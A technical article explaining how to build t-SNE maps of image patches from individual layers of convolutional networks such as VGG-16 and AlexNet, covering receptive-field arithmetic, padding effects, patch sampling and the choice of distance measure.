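# Mapping image patches in the layers of a convolutional network with t-SNE

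## Patches, layers and representation spaces

A patch map is a two-dimensional picture made of small pieces of photographs, in which two pieces lie close together when one layer of an image classifier produces similar numbers for both. Researchers draw such maps to study convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognise objects from labelled examples and that became the standard approach to image classification after 2012. The intermediate steps of such a network come from training, as millions of numerical weights, rather than from a programmer, so it can classify very well while its makers have little idea what its middle layers compute.

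Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) set out the patch-level method in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*. They took one layer at a time, collected its activations for patches from many images, and placed the patches in the plane with t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours close together.

### What a convolutional classifier computes

The network takes a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, and outputs one score per class. The scores add up to one, so people read them as probabilities. *Visualizing and Comparing AlexNet and VGG using Deconvolutional Layers* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2016), a workshop version of the same study, lists the scores for one photograph as 0.5956 for kit fox, 0.3576 for red fox, 0.0439 for grey fox, and nearly zero for coyote and Arctic fox.

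A convolutional network processes an image mainly with filters, which are small blocks of weights. The network places a filter over one spot of the input grid, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products and a constant, then moves the filter along and repeats. This sliding sum is called a convolution. The sum is large where the image locally resembles the pattern of weights. The results from one filter form a grid called a feature map. Because the same weights apply at every spot, a high value anywhere in the map indicates the same kind of pattern.

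Next comes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that keeps positive results and sets negative ones to zero. In symbols, the output of filter $i$ at position $(x,y)$ is

$$a^{i}_{x,y}=\max\Big(0,\; b_i+\sum_{u,v,c} w^{i}_{u,v,c}\; z^{c}_{x+u,\,y+v}\Big)$$

where $w^i$ holds the filter's weights, $b_i$ is its constant, and $z^c$ is the $c$-th grid of the layer below (a colour channel at first, a feature map later on). After some layers the network also shrinks the feature maps by pooling: from each small window, often two by two, it keeps only the largest value.

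A classifier stacks these operations. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes one example, AlexNet, which takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square and three colour channels deep, which move four pixels at a time. Four more convolutional layers follow, the last with 256 filters. Then come three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, so the units no longer form a grid. The last of these layers has 1000 units, one per class, and a function called softmax turns their values into the final scores. The network has 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection.

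### One position, one vector, one patch

A toy layer with three filters is enough to show where patches come in. Let the image be grey, with brightness 0 for black, 1 for grey and 2 for white, and let the filters be

$$F_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad F_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\0&0&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad F_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

with all constants at zero. $F_1$ gives a high value where the right side is lighter than the left, $F_2$ where the bottom is lighter than the top, and $F_3$ where the left is lighter than the right. At any one position all three filters cover the same nine pixels. Four different sets of nine pixels give these results after the ReLU:

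| Patch | Pixels, row by row | Outputs of $F_1$, $F_2$, $F_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 0 1 / 0 0 1 / 0 0 1 | (3, 0, 0) |
| Q | 0 0 1 / 0 0 1 / 0 1 1 | (3, 1, 0) |
| R | 1 0 0 / 1 0 0 / 1 0 0 | (0, 0, 3) |
| S | 1 1 2 / 1 1 2 / 1 1 2 | (3, 0, 0) |

For P, the first filter adds up the right-hand column and subtracts the left-hand one, which gives 3. The second gives 0 because the top and bottom rows are equal. The third gives −3, which the ReLU replaces with 0.

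The three numbers in a row of the last column, taken together, are the activation vector at that position. In general, a layer with $K$ filters yields at position $(x,y)$ the vector

$$h(x,y)=\big(a^{1}_{x,y},\,a^{2}_{x,y},\,\dots,\,a^{K}_{x,y}\big)$$

The vector $h(x,y)$ describes a piece of the image because it depends only on the pixels in that piece. A unit's receptive field is the region that can affect its output, and the patch is the part of the image that fills that region. In the toy layer, each patch is three pixels by three. A second layer of three-by-three filters would have patches of five pixels by five, since each of its filters covers a three-by-three block of positions in the first layer.

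Patches grow with depth and eventually cover most of the image. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, a patch is 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. But the receptive field is an outer limit, and pixels near its border may have little effect. *Do More Dropouts in Pool5 Feature Maps for Better Object Detection* (2014) cites evidence from Jonathan Long and colleagues that the features of such networks localise much more finely than their receptive field sizes suggest.

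Each patch's activation vector gives the coordinates of a point in the layer's representation space, which has one axis per filter. The toy layer's space has three axes, and the spaces of VGG-16's convolutional layers have between 64 and 512. A photograph produces one point for each position in the layer. Because each layer has its own space, the same corner of a photograph can have quite different neighbours in two layers' spaces.

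Distances in this space may not match distances between pixels. In the toy example, S is P with every pixel one step brighter. In pixel space, S is further from P than Q is (a straight-line distance of 3 versus 1). In representation space, S and P coincide, because each of the three filters subtracts as much as it adds, so a uniform change of brightness cancels out. A layer discards some differences between patches and keeps others, and it is usually impossible to guess which from its weights. A patch map is meant to show, by example, which patches the layer turns into nearly the same vector.

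### The patches that most excite one filter

An older and still common practice is to examine filters one at a time. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) computed the activation of a single unit in the last pooled layer of an AlexNet-type network on about ten million held-out image regions. They then sorted the regions by activation, removed near-duplicates and displayed the top scorers. Some units' top regions were easy to name, such as people, text or red blobs, but one unit responded most strongly to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

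Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did much the same with the nine strongest activations of each feature map. They came upon a different trouble. For one filter in the fifth layer the nine patches seemed to have little in common. Only when they projected the activation back to the pixels, with a method that reconstructs the image structure behind a chosen activation, did the shared cause turn up. It was the grass in the background, and the objects in front of it had nothing to do with the matter. (Patch maps inherit this difficulty, since a viewer who sees a group of patches still has to work out what they share.)

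In representation space, the top patches for a filter are the points furthest along one axis, so listing them leaves most of the space undescribed. A patch with middling values on forty filters may never come near the top of any list, yet that combination of values can be what separates it from other patches. In the toy layer, for example, the patches P, Q and S tie when ranked by $F_1$, but Q differs slightly from the other two along another axis.

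Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that the axes of a layer's representation space, which correspond to individual units, are no more meaningful than random directions. They searched a set of held-out images for those that maximise a single coordinate, $\langle\phi(x),e_i\rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activations on image $x$, and then for those that maximise a random mixture of coordinates, $\langle\phi(x),v\rangle$. In both a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, the images for a random direction looked as coherent as the images for a unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning resides in the space as a whole and not in the individual units.

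That conclusion probably goes too far, because the comparison relied on looking at rows of top-scoring images, which can seem coherent for many reasons. Later papers also give evidence against it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that unit directions match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do, and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many interpretable units in state-of-the-art models. One would also expect the axes to matter because the ReLU acts on each filter's output separately, so rotating the axes first would change the result. But some units, like the one for dog faces and dot arrays, respond to more than one kind of image. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives it as one of the main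 reasons for preferring directions (combinations of neurons) over single neurons.

This dispute does not affect a patch map built on straight-line distance. Rotating the axes leaves the distance between two points unchanged, so the map comes out alike whether or not the individual filters are meaningful. As a result, the map alone does not show which filters brought two patches together.

### One point for each whole image

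The other older practice uses whole vectors, but only one per photograph. Krizhevsky and his co-authors used an early version of it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, where they showed, for each of five test images, the training images with the closest vectors in the last hidden layer. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) applied t-SNE to such vectors and drew each image of the ImageNet validation set as a dot, coloured by broad category. Vectors from a late hidden layer fell into clear semantic groups, but those from the first pooling layer did not.

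The best-known maps of this kind display the images themselves. Karpathy, in *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, ran 50,000 validation images through a network, took the 4096 values of a late fully connected layer (the "CNN code") for each one, and drew each image at the position t-SNE gave it. Other work maps whole images at successive layers. Fleuret's course slides, *Looking at activations*, map small colour photographs this way in a 66-layer network, where the classes start out thoroughly mixed and separate with depth. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, also found that the arrangement becomes more organised from layer to layer, and that a network can lose structure within a class along the way.

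Maps of whole images are easy to mistake for patch maps. AlexNet's last pooling layer outputs 256 numbers at each position in a six-by-six grid, or 9216 numbers per image. If all of these are joined into one vector, the photograph is a single point in a space of 9216 dimensions. Treating each position separately instead gives 36 points in a space of 256 dimensions, one for each patch. A map can then place the grass behind a dog next to the grass behind a tractor, which it can't do when each photograph is a single point.

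The choice matters even more for early layers. A whole-image vector has separate entries for each position, so two photographs with the same fur in opposite corners get very different vectors, even if the layer's outputs for the fur are identical. The lack of semantic groups in Donahue and colleagues' first-layer picture is therefore weak evidence about how that layer arranges patches.

Whole images have the advantage of class labels, so each dot can be coloured by class and anyone can check whether the colours separate. A patch inherits only the label of its source photograph, which may not describe what the patch shows. For example, a patch labelled "kit fox" may contain only sand. Interpreting a patch map therefore depends largely on looking at the patches.

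### The study that set out the method

Yu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research in Beijing, wanted to understand how convolutional networks work internally. At the time, error rates on ImageNet were falling fast, but explanations lagged behind. They proposed visualizing each layer in two ways. The first was a patch map of the layer's representation space. The second applied Zeiler and Fergus's back-projection method to all of the layer's activations at once, to show how much of an input image survives at that depth. They also wanted to compare two networks of different depths to see what the deeper one gains.

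The deeper one was VGG-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested networks of increasing depth with very small (3×3-pixel) filters, and they released their two best models to the public. The released VGG-16 had a top-1 error of 29.5% on the ImageNet validation set, meaning that its highest-scoring class was wrong for 29.5% of the images when it was given a single central view of each.

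The shallower network was AlexNet, which Yu and colleagues retrained without local response normalisation, a step that rescales each filter's output according to the outputs of other filters at the same position. Their copy had a top-1 error of 42.6%, again from one central view, close to the 42.9% that Donahue and colleagues had got from their own rebuilt AlexNet. Besides being shallower, AlexNet has larger early filters than VGG-16, and most of its layers have fewer filters than VGG-16's later layers.

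Their case for taking all the filters of a layer together was modest. They wrote that methods showing one filter or neuron at a time "only partially reveal the internal work mechanism", because each filter is just one dimension of the space and its top patches show even that dimension incompletely. They did not go as far as Szegedy and colleagues, who had claimed that single units carry no special meaning. The 2014 version of their own paper even ends with a gallery of individual VGG-16 filters.

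## Choosing layers and sampling patches

Yu and colleagues showed patch maps for two of VGG-16's convolutional layers, c4_1, the first layer in the fourth group of convolutions, and c5_3, the last convolutional layer. Both layers have 512 filters, so their representation spaces have the same number of axes, but the patches are 60 pixels wide at c4_1 and 196 pixels wide at c5_3.

The choice of layer therefore sets the scale of the patches. A 60-pixel patch might show an eye or a stretch of water, while a 196-pixel patch can show a whole animal and most of its surroundings. These widths can be calculated from the network's design alone, and the same calculation shows how much of each patch falls outside the photograph.

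### Computing the size of a patch

Two numbers describe the receptive fields of layer $l$: their width $r_l$ in pixels, and the stride $S_l$, which is the distance in pixels between the fields of neighbouring positions. Starting from a single pixel, with $r_0=1$ and $S_0=1$, each layer updates them as follows:

$$r_l=r_{l-1}+(k_l-1)\,S_{l-1},\qquad S_l=S_{l-1}\,s_l$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the layer's filters or pooling windows, and $s_l$ is how many positions they move at a time on the grid below. Each filter or window covers $k_l$ positions in the layer below. The first has a receptive field $r_{l-1}$ pixels wide, and each additional one widens the combined field by $S_{l-1}$ pixels.

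In VGG-16, every convolution has $k=3$ and $s=1$, so it adds twice the current stride to the width. Every pooling layer has $k=2$ and $s=2$, so it adds the current stride to the width and then doubles the stride. The first two convolutions give widths of 3 and 5 pixels, and pooling gives 6, at stride 2. The second group gives 10 and 14, then 16 after pooling, at stride 4. The third gives 24, 32 and 40, then 44 after pooling, at stride 8. The fourth gives 44 + 2 × 8 = 60 at c4_1, then 76 and 92, then 100 after pooling, at stride 16. The fifth gives 132, 164 and, at c5_3, 196. These are the values Yu and colleagues published.

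The recursion also has a closed form, which Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derived in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*:

$$r_L=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

"Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks" extends the calculation to networks in which several paths lead from the image to the same layer, such as ResNet, where shortcuts carry a layer's output past the next few layers. If the receptive fields of the paths have the same center, the layer's receptive field is the largest of them. At the final feature maps, the receptive field is 212 pixels wide for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1311 for Inception-v3. Patches from late layers of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 can therefore be wider than the input image.

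### Patches that run off the photograph

VGG-16 applies zero padding before each convolution, adding a one-pixel border of zeros around the grid so that the output has as many positions as the input. The field of a unit near the edge of a feature map therefore extends past the edge of the photograph.

A field can extend past the image's edge by at most the total padding in pixels, $P_l=P_{l-1}+p_l\,S_{l-1}$, where $p_l$ is the padding that layer $l$ adds and $P_0=0$. If positions and pixels both count from zero, the field of position $i$ runs from pixel $S_l\,i-P_l$ to pixel $S_l\,i-P_l+r_l-1$. The total padding is 26 pixels at c4_1 and 90 at c5_3.

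For c4_1 the field of position $i$ therefore runs from $8i-26$ to $8i+33$. It lies inside a 224-pixel image, whose pixels run from 0 to 223, when $i$ is between 4 and 23. That is 20 of the 28 positions in each direction. For c5_3 the field runs from $16i-90$ to $16i+105$, and only positions 6 and 7 out of 14 qualify. Here are the same counts for several layers:

| Layer | Field width (pixels) | Stride (pixels) | Positions | Positions with field wholly inside | Share |
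|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1_2 | 5 | 1 | 224 × 224 | 220 × 220 | 96% |
| c2_2 | 14 | 2 | 112 × 112 | 106 × 106 | 90% |
| c3_3 | 40 | 4 | 56 × 56 | 46 × 46 | 67% |
| c4_1 | 60 | 8 | 28 × 28 | 20 × 20 | 51% |
| c4_3 | 92 | 8 | 28 × 28 | 16 × 16 | 33% |
| c5_1 | 132 | 16 | 14 × 14 | 6 × 6 | 18% |
| c5_3 | 196 | 16 | 14 × 14 | 2 × 2 | 2% |

At c5_3, only four patches per photograph are complete, and each covers about three quarters of the image. All the others extend into the padding. In the corner patches, only 106 of the receptive field's 196 pixels in each direction belong to the photograph, or 29% of the field's area. If each patch shows the full receptive field, a map of c5_3 is close to a map of whole images when it uses only complete patches, and otherwise consists largely of patches with blank margins.

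### The part of the field that matters

The practical situation is better than that, because pixels near the border of a field usually have little influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced this to the number of paths through the network. Take a row of pixels and three layers of filters three wide, with all weights equal to one. The top unit has a field of seven pixels, and the numbers of paths from those pixels to the unit are

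$$1,\;3,\;6,\;7,\;6,\;3,\;1$$

In one dimension, the central pixel has seven paths to the output and each outermost pixel has one. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the centre has 49 paths and each corner has one.

As layers accumulate, this profile approaches a Gaussian (a bell curve). For $n$ such layers of width $k$, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

which grows with the square root of the depth, while the full field grows in proportion to the depth. With four times as many layers, the full field is about four times as wide but the influential region only twice as wide. Luo and colleagues called the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field, and they measured influence by the derivative of the output with respect to each input pixel.

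Their proof covers simplified networks without the ReLU and extends to ReLU networks only under extra independence assumptions, so the measurements on trained networks are more useful here. In a ResNet trained to label street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide, but the effective field was only about 100 pixels in diameter before training and about 150 afterwards. In a second ResNet, which classified images 32 pixels wide, the full field was 74 pixels wide, yet the effective field still did not fill the image. Training enlarged the effective field in both networks, so a calculation from random weights would have underestimated its size.

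Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had earlier measured field sizes more directly. They used two AlexNet networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places, a collection of 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they picked the images that activated it most and covered an 11-pixel-wide square of each image with random content. They moved the square across the image in steps of three pixels, making about 5000 altered copies per image, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed each time. Then they centred the resulting maps on the unit's position and averaged them.

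| Layer | Full field (pixels) | Measured, Places network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

In the first pooled layer nearly the whole field matters, but in the last one the measured width is little more than a third of the full width. (The AlexNet of Yu and colleagues has a field of 167 pixels at the last pooling layer rather than 195. Their figures imply pooling windows two positions wide, and those of Zhou and colleagues imply three. Networks that share a name can have different patch sizes, so it's best to run the recursion on the copy in use.)

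Occlusion and derivatives are quite different measures, so it is encouraging that both give an influential part roughly a third of the full width in deep layers. Neither group measured VGG-16, but if the same proportion held at c5_3, the effective field would be some 60 to 70 pixels wide. A 72-pixel field would lie wholly inside the photograph at 10 × 10 of the 14 × 14 positions instead of 2 × 2. This width is a guess, and probably too low for patch maps, because Zhou and colleagues measured single units on the images that activated them most, whereas an activation vector depends on every pixel that any of its 512 filters uses.

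In a deep map, therefore, a patch cropped at its full 196 pixels shows much that had little effect on the vector, and two patches may be neighbours because of their centres alone. The name for the influential region, "effective receptive field", also has another meaning. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, used it for the whole area that can influence a unit, which Luo and colleagues called the theoretical field.

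### What padding does to the vectors

Zeros at the border can cause problems in the deeper layers, where they usually don't resemble ordinary input. Each filter adds a constant bias, so even a blank image produces non-zero values inside the feature maps, which the next layer then surrounds with zeros.

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) made the effect visible by feeding an all-zero image to a traffic-light detector. The first layer's output was uniform. In the second layer, a rim one pixel wide differed from the rest, and in later layers it thickened into lines that spread inwards. The lines also affected detection in real photographs, where a clearly visible traffic light in the affected band scored 7% and shifting the picture up or down restored a high score.

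The network's design determines which sides padding affects. ResNet and MobileNet shrink their feature maps using padded convolutions with a stride of two, which use the zeros only on the left and top of a 224-pixel image. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained such networks on 225-pixel images, where the padding is even, and the top-1 accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 75.65% to 76.01%. VGG networks avoid this asymmetry because their pooling layers have no padding. Patches from the left and right edges are therefore comparable in a map of VGG-16, but may not be in a map of ResNet.

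Padding also lets a network encode where a patch lies in the image. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze a trained VGG-16, combined feature maps from five depths, and trained one small convolutional layer to predict each point's horizontal or vertical coordinate from them. On new photographs, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.742 with the true horizontal coordinate and 0.816 with the vertical one. The same layer applied directly to the pixels scored 0.012 and 0.131. On plain white images, which contain no visual clues to position, the correlations using VGG-16 features rose to 0.873 and 0.927. Islam and colleagues attributed this position information to zero padding.

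In a patch map, two identical pieces of sky can therefore have different vectors if one was in a corner, and a group of "sky" patches may be tight partly because its patches all come from the top of the picture. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, because a trained readout can pick up a signal that contributes very little to the distance between two vectors, and because Islam and colleagues read from five depths at once rather than from one layer.

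Leaving out positions near the edge reduces the effects of padding, and at c4_1 it still leaves the central 20 × 20 positions to sample from. However, it shifts the sample towards whatever photographers put in the middle, because sky and ground appear more often near the edges. It also doesn't remove the effects of padding completely. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared activations with and without zero padding and found differences at the centre of the image as well.

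At c5_3 the strict rule leaves only four patches per photograph, and they are almost identical. A looser rule, such as dropping the outermost one or two rings of positions, is more practical. Another option is a larger input, since convolutional layers accept images of any size. With 448-pixel images, 16 × 16 of the 28 × 28 positions at c5_3 have complete receptive fields. But enlarging the photographs to this size makes objects appear at twice the scale usual in training, which may change the vectors.

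### One position per photograph, or all of them

One photograph yields 784 vectors at c4_1, so 1000 photographs yield 784,000, but most of this sample is repetition because neighbouring fields overlap. At c4_1 they are 8 pixels apart and share 52 of their 60 columns. At c5_3 they share 180 of 196, and the only two fields in a row of 14 that don't overlap each other are the first and last.

Overlapping patches from the same photograph easily become neighbours. Each inner position has eight others around it, and the eight nearest vectors to a patch may well be slightly shifted copies of the same view. t-SNE then draws a tight clump for each photograph. These clumps are weak evidence about the layer, because almost any function that changes gradually as the image shifts would produce them, including many networks with random weights. Patches from the same photograph are also alike in lighting,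 focus and colour cast, even where they don't overlap. A score computed afterwards can exclude neighbours from the same image, but they have already shaped the layout.

Drawing one random position from each photograph removes the problem. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) took one vector from each of a million images, avoiding the edges. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) did the same with 300,000 images, taking one of the 14 × 14 positions in a middle layer and also avoiding the edges.

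Taking all positions is useful with a handful of photographs, because it shows how a layer divides up a scene, for instance whether it separates an animal's outline from its fur. For a general map, one compromise is to take several positions per photograph, spaced so that their receptive fields don't overlap. At c4_1 that requires a gap of eight positions, which allows nine complete patches per photograph. Patches from the same photograph still share its lighting and camera.

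The one direct comparison is in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (Purvine, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which sampled a ResNet-18's activations on 50,000 small photographs, once with a random position per image and once with every position. The paper summarised each sample as a graph of linked clusters, and the two graphs branched in similar ways. Someone who takes every position from only 500 photographs can't rely on this result, because both samples drew on all 50,000 photographs and so had plenty of variety. A graph of clusters is also much coarser than a list of nearest neighbours, so it could miss differences between the samples.

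### Objects, backgrounds and the choice of photographs

Patches sampled at uniformly random positions often show grass, wall or sky. They are representative of what the layer processes, so uniform sampling is the right choice for studying how the space as a whole is arranged. Someone interested in objects may prefer to sample patches that contain them, but the map will then no longer reflect how common each kind of patch is.

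Purvine and colleagues tried several ways of choosing patches. One was to take the position with the longest activation vector in each image. Another was to separate object from background with a segmentation program, then take the position whose receptive field contained the most object pixels or the most background pixels. In the next-to-last layer, the classes were visibly better separated with object patches than with random ones. Background patches also separated by class in that layer, and a numerical measure of class purity changed little with the type of sampling.

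A late "background" patch in that network very probably has the object in its receptive field, so the result is weak evidence that backgrounds alone reveal the class. The photographs were only 32 pixels wide, and sixteen layers of three-by-three filters have a field of 33 pixels before any stride enlarges it. The comparison would be cleaner at a layer like c4_1, where a 60-pixel patch can miss the object entirely.

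The source of the photographs matters more in deeper layers. Zhou and colleagues passed about 200,000 images, half centred on objects and half showing scenes, through their ImageNet and Places networks, and looked at the 100 images with the highest average activation in each layer. At the second pooling layer, 55% of the top images for the ImageNet network came from ImageNet, compared with 47% for the Places network. At the last hidden layer, the shares were 78% and 24%. A map of a deep layer made only from object photographs may therefore miss regions that scenes would occupy.

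Patches can come from the photographs the network trained on or from held-out ones. Carter and colleagues deliberately used training photographs because they wanted to see what the model had learned to recognise. However, training has fitted the weights to exactly those images, so patches from one class may sit closer together than patches from new photographs of that class would. Held-out photographs are therefore safer for any claim about how the network handles images in general. Comparing the two kinds would also be informative.

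Carter and colleagues generally used a million patches but found that 100,000 were often enough. They judged this by the look of an atlas, which averages many vectors in each cell, so 100,000 is only a starting point for a map of individual patches. The sample must be large enough to show the rarest group one hopes to see. A kind of patch that occurs at one position in 10,000 contributes about ten points to a sample of 100,000, and probably none to a sample of 5000. When several patches come from each photograph, the number of photographs is a better guide to the sample's variety than the number of patches.

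### What a report of a patch map must give

The main text of Yu and colleagues' paper gives the field sizes, the strides and the 224-pixel input, but not the number of patches in the maps, the photographs they came from, or the rule for picking positions. It names the ImageNet validation set as the source of the top patches for individual filters, but the patches in the maps may or may not come from the same set. So a reader can't tell whether a dense area of the c5_3 map consists of many similar photographs or of overlapping views of a few, or how many of its patches extended into the padding. These omissions don't make the maps wrong, but nobody can reproduce them exactly or rule out the trivial explanation from the text alone.

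Purvine and colleagues set a better example with a checklist covering the scripts for each type of sampling, the random seeds, the software versions and the settings of every graph. For a patch map, a few lines would cover the essentials: the released VGG-16 weights, central crops of 224 pixels, layer c4_1 after the ReLU, the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, and one position per photograph, drawn at random with a stated seed from the central 20 × 20 positions. The map should come with a file listing the photograph and position for every point, so that others can recover each patch and check whether a group consists of patches from the same part of the frame.

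## Choosing a distance between patches

The sampled activation vectors form a table with one row per patch and one column, called a channel, per filter. t-SNE uses only the distances between rows, and the analyst must choose how to measure them. Rotating the axes of the representation space does not change straight-line distances, but stretching a single axis does. The network's outputs do not determine how far to stretch each axis, so two analysts who scale the axes differently can get different neighbours from the same network and patches.

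### Four common choices

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two activation vectors $x$ and $y$. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them:

$$d_E(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2},\qquad d_C(x,y)=1-\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The other two options change the vectors first and then apply Euclidean distance. Per-channel standardisation replaces $x_i$ with $(x_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the sample. Whitening also removes correlations between channels, and it amounts to the distance

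$$d_W(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-y)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of channels varies together.

After the ReLU, no value is negative and many are zero, which affects all four distances. *Network Trimming* (2016) reports that 631 neurons in VGG-16 output zero more than 90% of the time, and that zeros are most common in the higher convolutional layers and the fully connected layers.

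A map based on Euclidean distance tends to group weakly activating patches together, whatever they show, because their vectors are all near the origin. For example, if three patches have vectors U = (1, 0), V = (0, 1) and W = (10, 0), then U is 1.4 from V and 9 from W, even though U and V have no active filter in common. The cosine distance is 0 between U and W and 1 between U and V, which is the maximum for vectors without negative entries. Cosine distance ignores how strongly a patch activates the layer and compares only which filters it activates and in what proportion. It is unreliable for very weak patches, where a small activation in one filter can determine the vector's direction, and it is undefined for a vector of zeros.

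If every vector is scaled to length one, the squared Euclidean distance between two of them equals $2\,d_C$, twice their cosine distance. Cosine distance therefore ignores the vectors' original lengths and depends only on the straight-line distance between the scaled vectors. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) sets out the relation formally.

Standardisation gives every channel the same variance, which favours filters that are rarely active. Suppose a filter has one fixed value on a share $p$ of the patches and is zero on the rest. After standardisation, a patch that activates it and a patch that doesn't differ on that channel by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That is 2 when $p$ is one half and about 10 when $p$ is one in a hundred. With $p$ at one in a thousand, this single channel adds about 1000 to the squared distance, and all 512 channels of a VGG-16 layer together average only 1024. One rare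 filter can then isolate a patch from everything else. (Subtracting the mean has no effect on Euclidean distance. It does affect cosine, because zeros become negative numbers and two patches start to look alike for lacking the same things.)

Whitening goes further and gives equal variance to every direction, including directions that contain little besides noise. It also needs plenty of data. The covariance matrix of 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, and with only 500 patches in general position, whitening puts every pair at the same distance, which leaves no structure to map. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that whitening, and an objective that emphasised angle, could improve feature visualizations (images optimised to produce a chosen activation pattern). This is sometimes a reason to try whitening, but Carter and colleagues used both techniques to make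 the images, not the layout, and wrote that they did not yet fully understand why whitening helped.

### Reducing to 50 dimensions first

Many analysts shorten the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA) before running t-SNE. PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the first 50 directions gives each patch 50 coordinates. Hoyt and Owen did this at every layer they mapped except the last, which has only ten outputs. They noted that using the same number of dimensions across layers gives the layers more closely aligned starting points, which makes their maps easier to compare.

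Their vectors described whole images and had many thousands of entries in the early layers. A patch vector from VGG-16 has at most 512 entries, so PCA saves much less computation and can usually be skipped.

PCA can only shrink the Euclidean distances between patches, because it removes their differences along the discarded directions. The share of variance kept is worth reporting, but a high share does not rule out the loss of rare features. A filter that responds to one patch in a thousand adds little to the total variance, so PCA may well drop the direction that distinguishes those patches.

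Any standardisation has to come before PCA, because doubling a channel's values quadruples its variance and may bring it into the first 50 components. For a cosine map, it is simplest to scale the vectors to length one, run PCA, and use Euclidean distance on the result. PCA subtracts the mean, so cosines taken afterwards measure angles from the average patch instead of from zero.

### The same network with different neighbours

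The ReLU has a simple property that causes trouble for distances. For any positive $\lambda$,

$$\max(0,\lambda z)=\lambda\max(0,z)$$

Multiply all of a filter's weights, and its constant, by $\lambda$. Its output is now $\lambda$ times what it was, at every position in every image. Then divide by $\lambda$ every weight that the next layer applies to this channel. Each product in the next layer's sum is unchanged:

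$$\frac{w}{\lambda}\cdot \lambda a = w\,a$$

The next layer and all later layers produce the same outputs as before, so the class scores are identical for every possible image. In the layer itself, however, one axis of the representation space is $\lambda$ times as long.

Rescaling a channel can change a patch's nearest neighbour even when the next layer's weights are adjusted to keep its output the same. For example, three patches have activations A = (2, 1), B = (2, 3) and C = (5, 1) in two channels. B is 2 from A and C is 3 from A, so B is nearest. Doubling the second channel gives A = (2, 2), B = (2, 6) and C = (5, 2). B is now 4 from A and C is still 3 away, so C is nearest. Before the doubling, a filter in the next layer with weights (1, 2) gives 4, 8 and 7 for A, B and C. After the doubling, the same filter with its second weight halved, (1, 1), gives the same values.

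| Second channel multiplied by | Euclidean distance A–B | Euclidean distance A–C | Cosine similarity A–B | Cosine similarity A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Cosine doesn't escape. It prefers C at first, and changes to B when the second channel is tripled.

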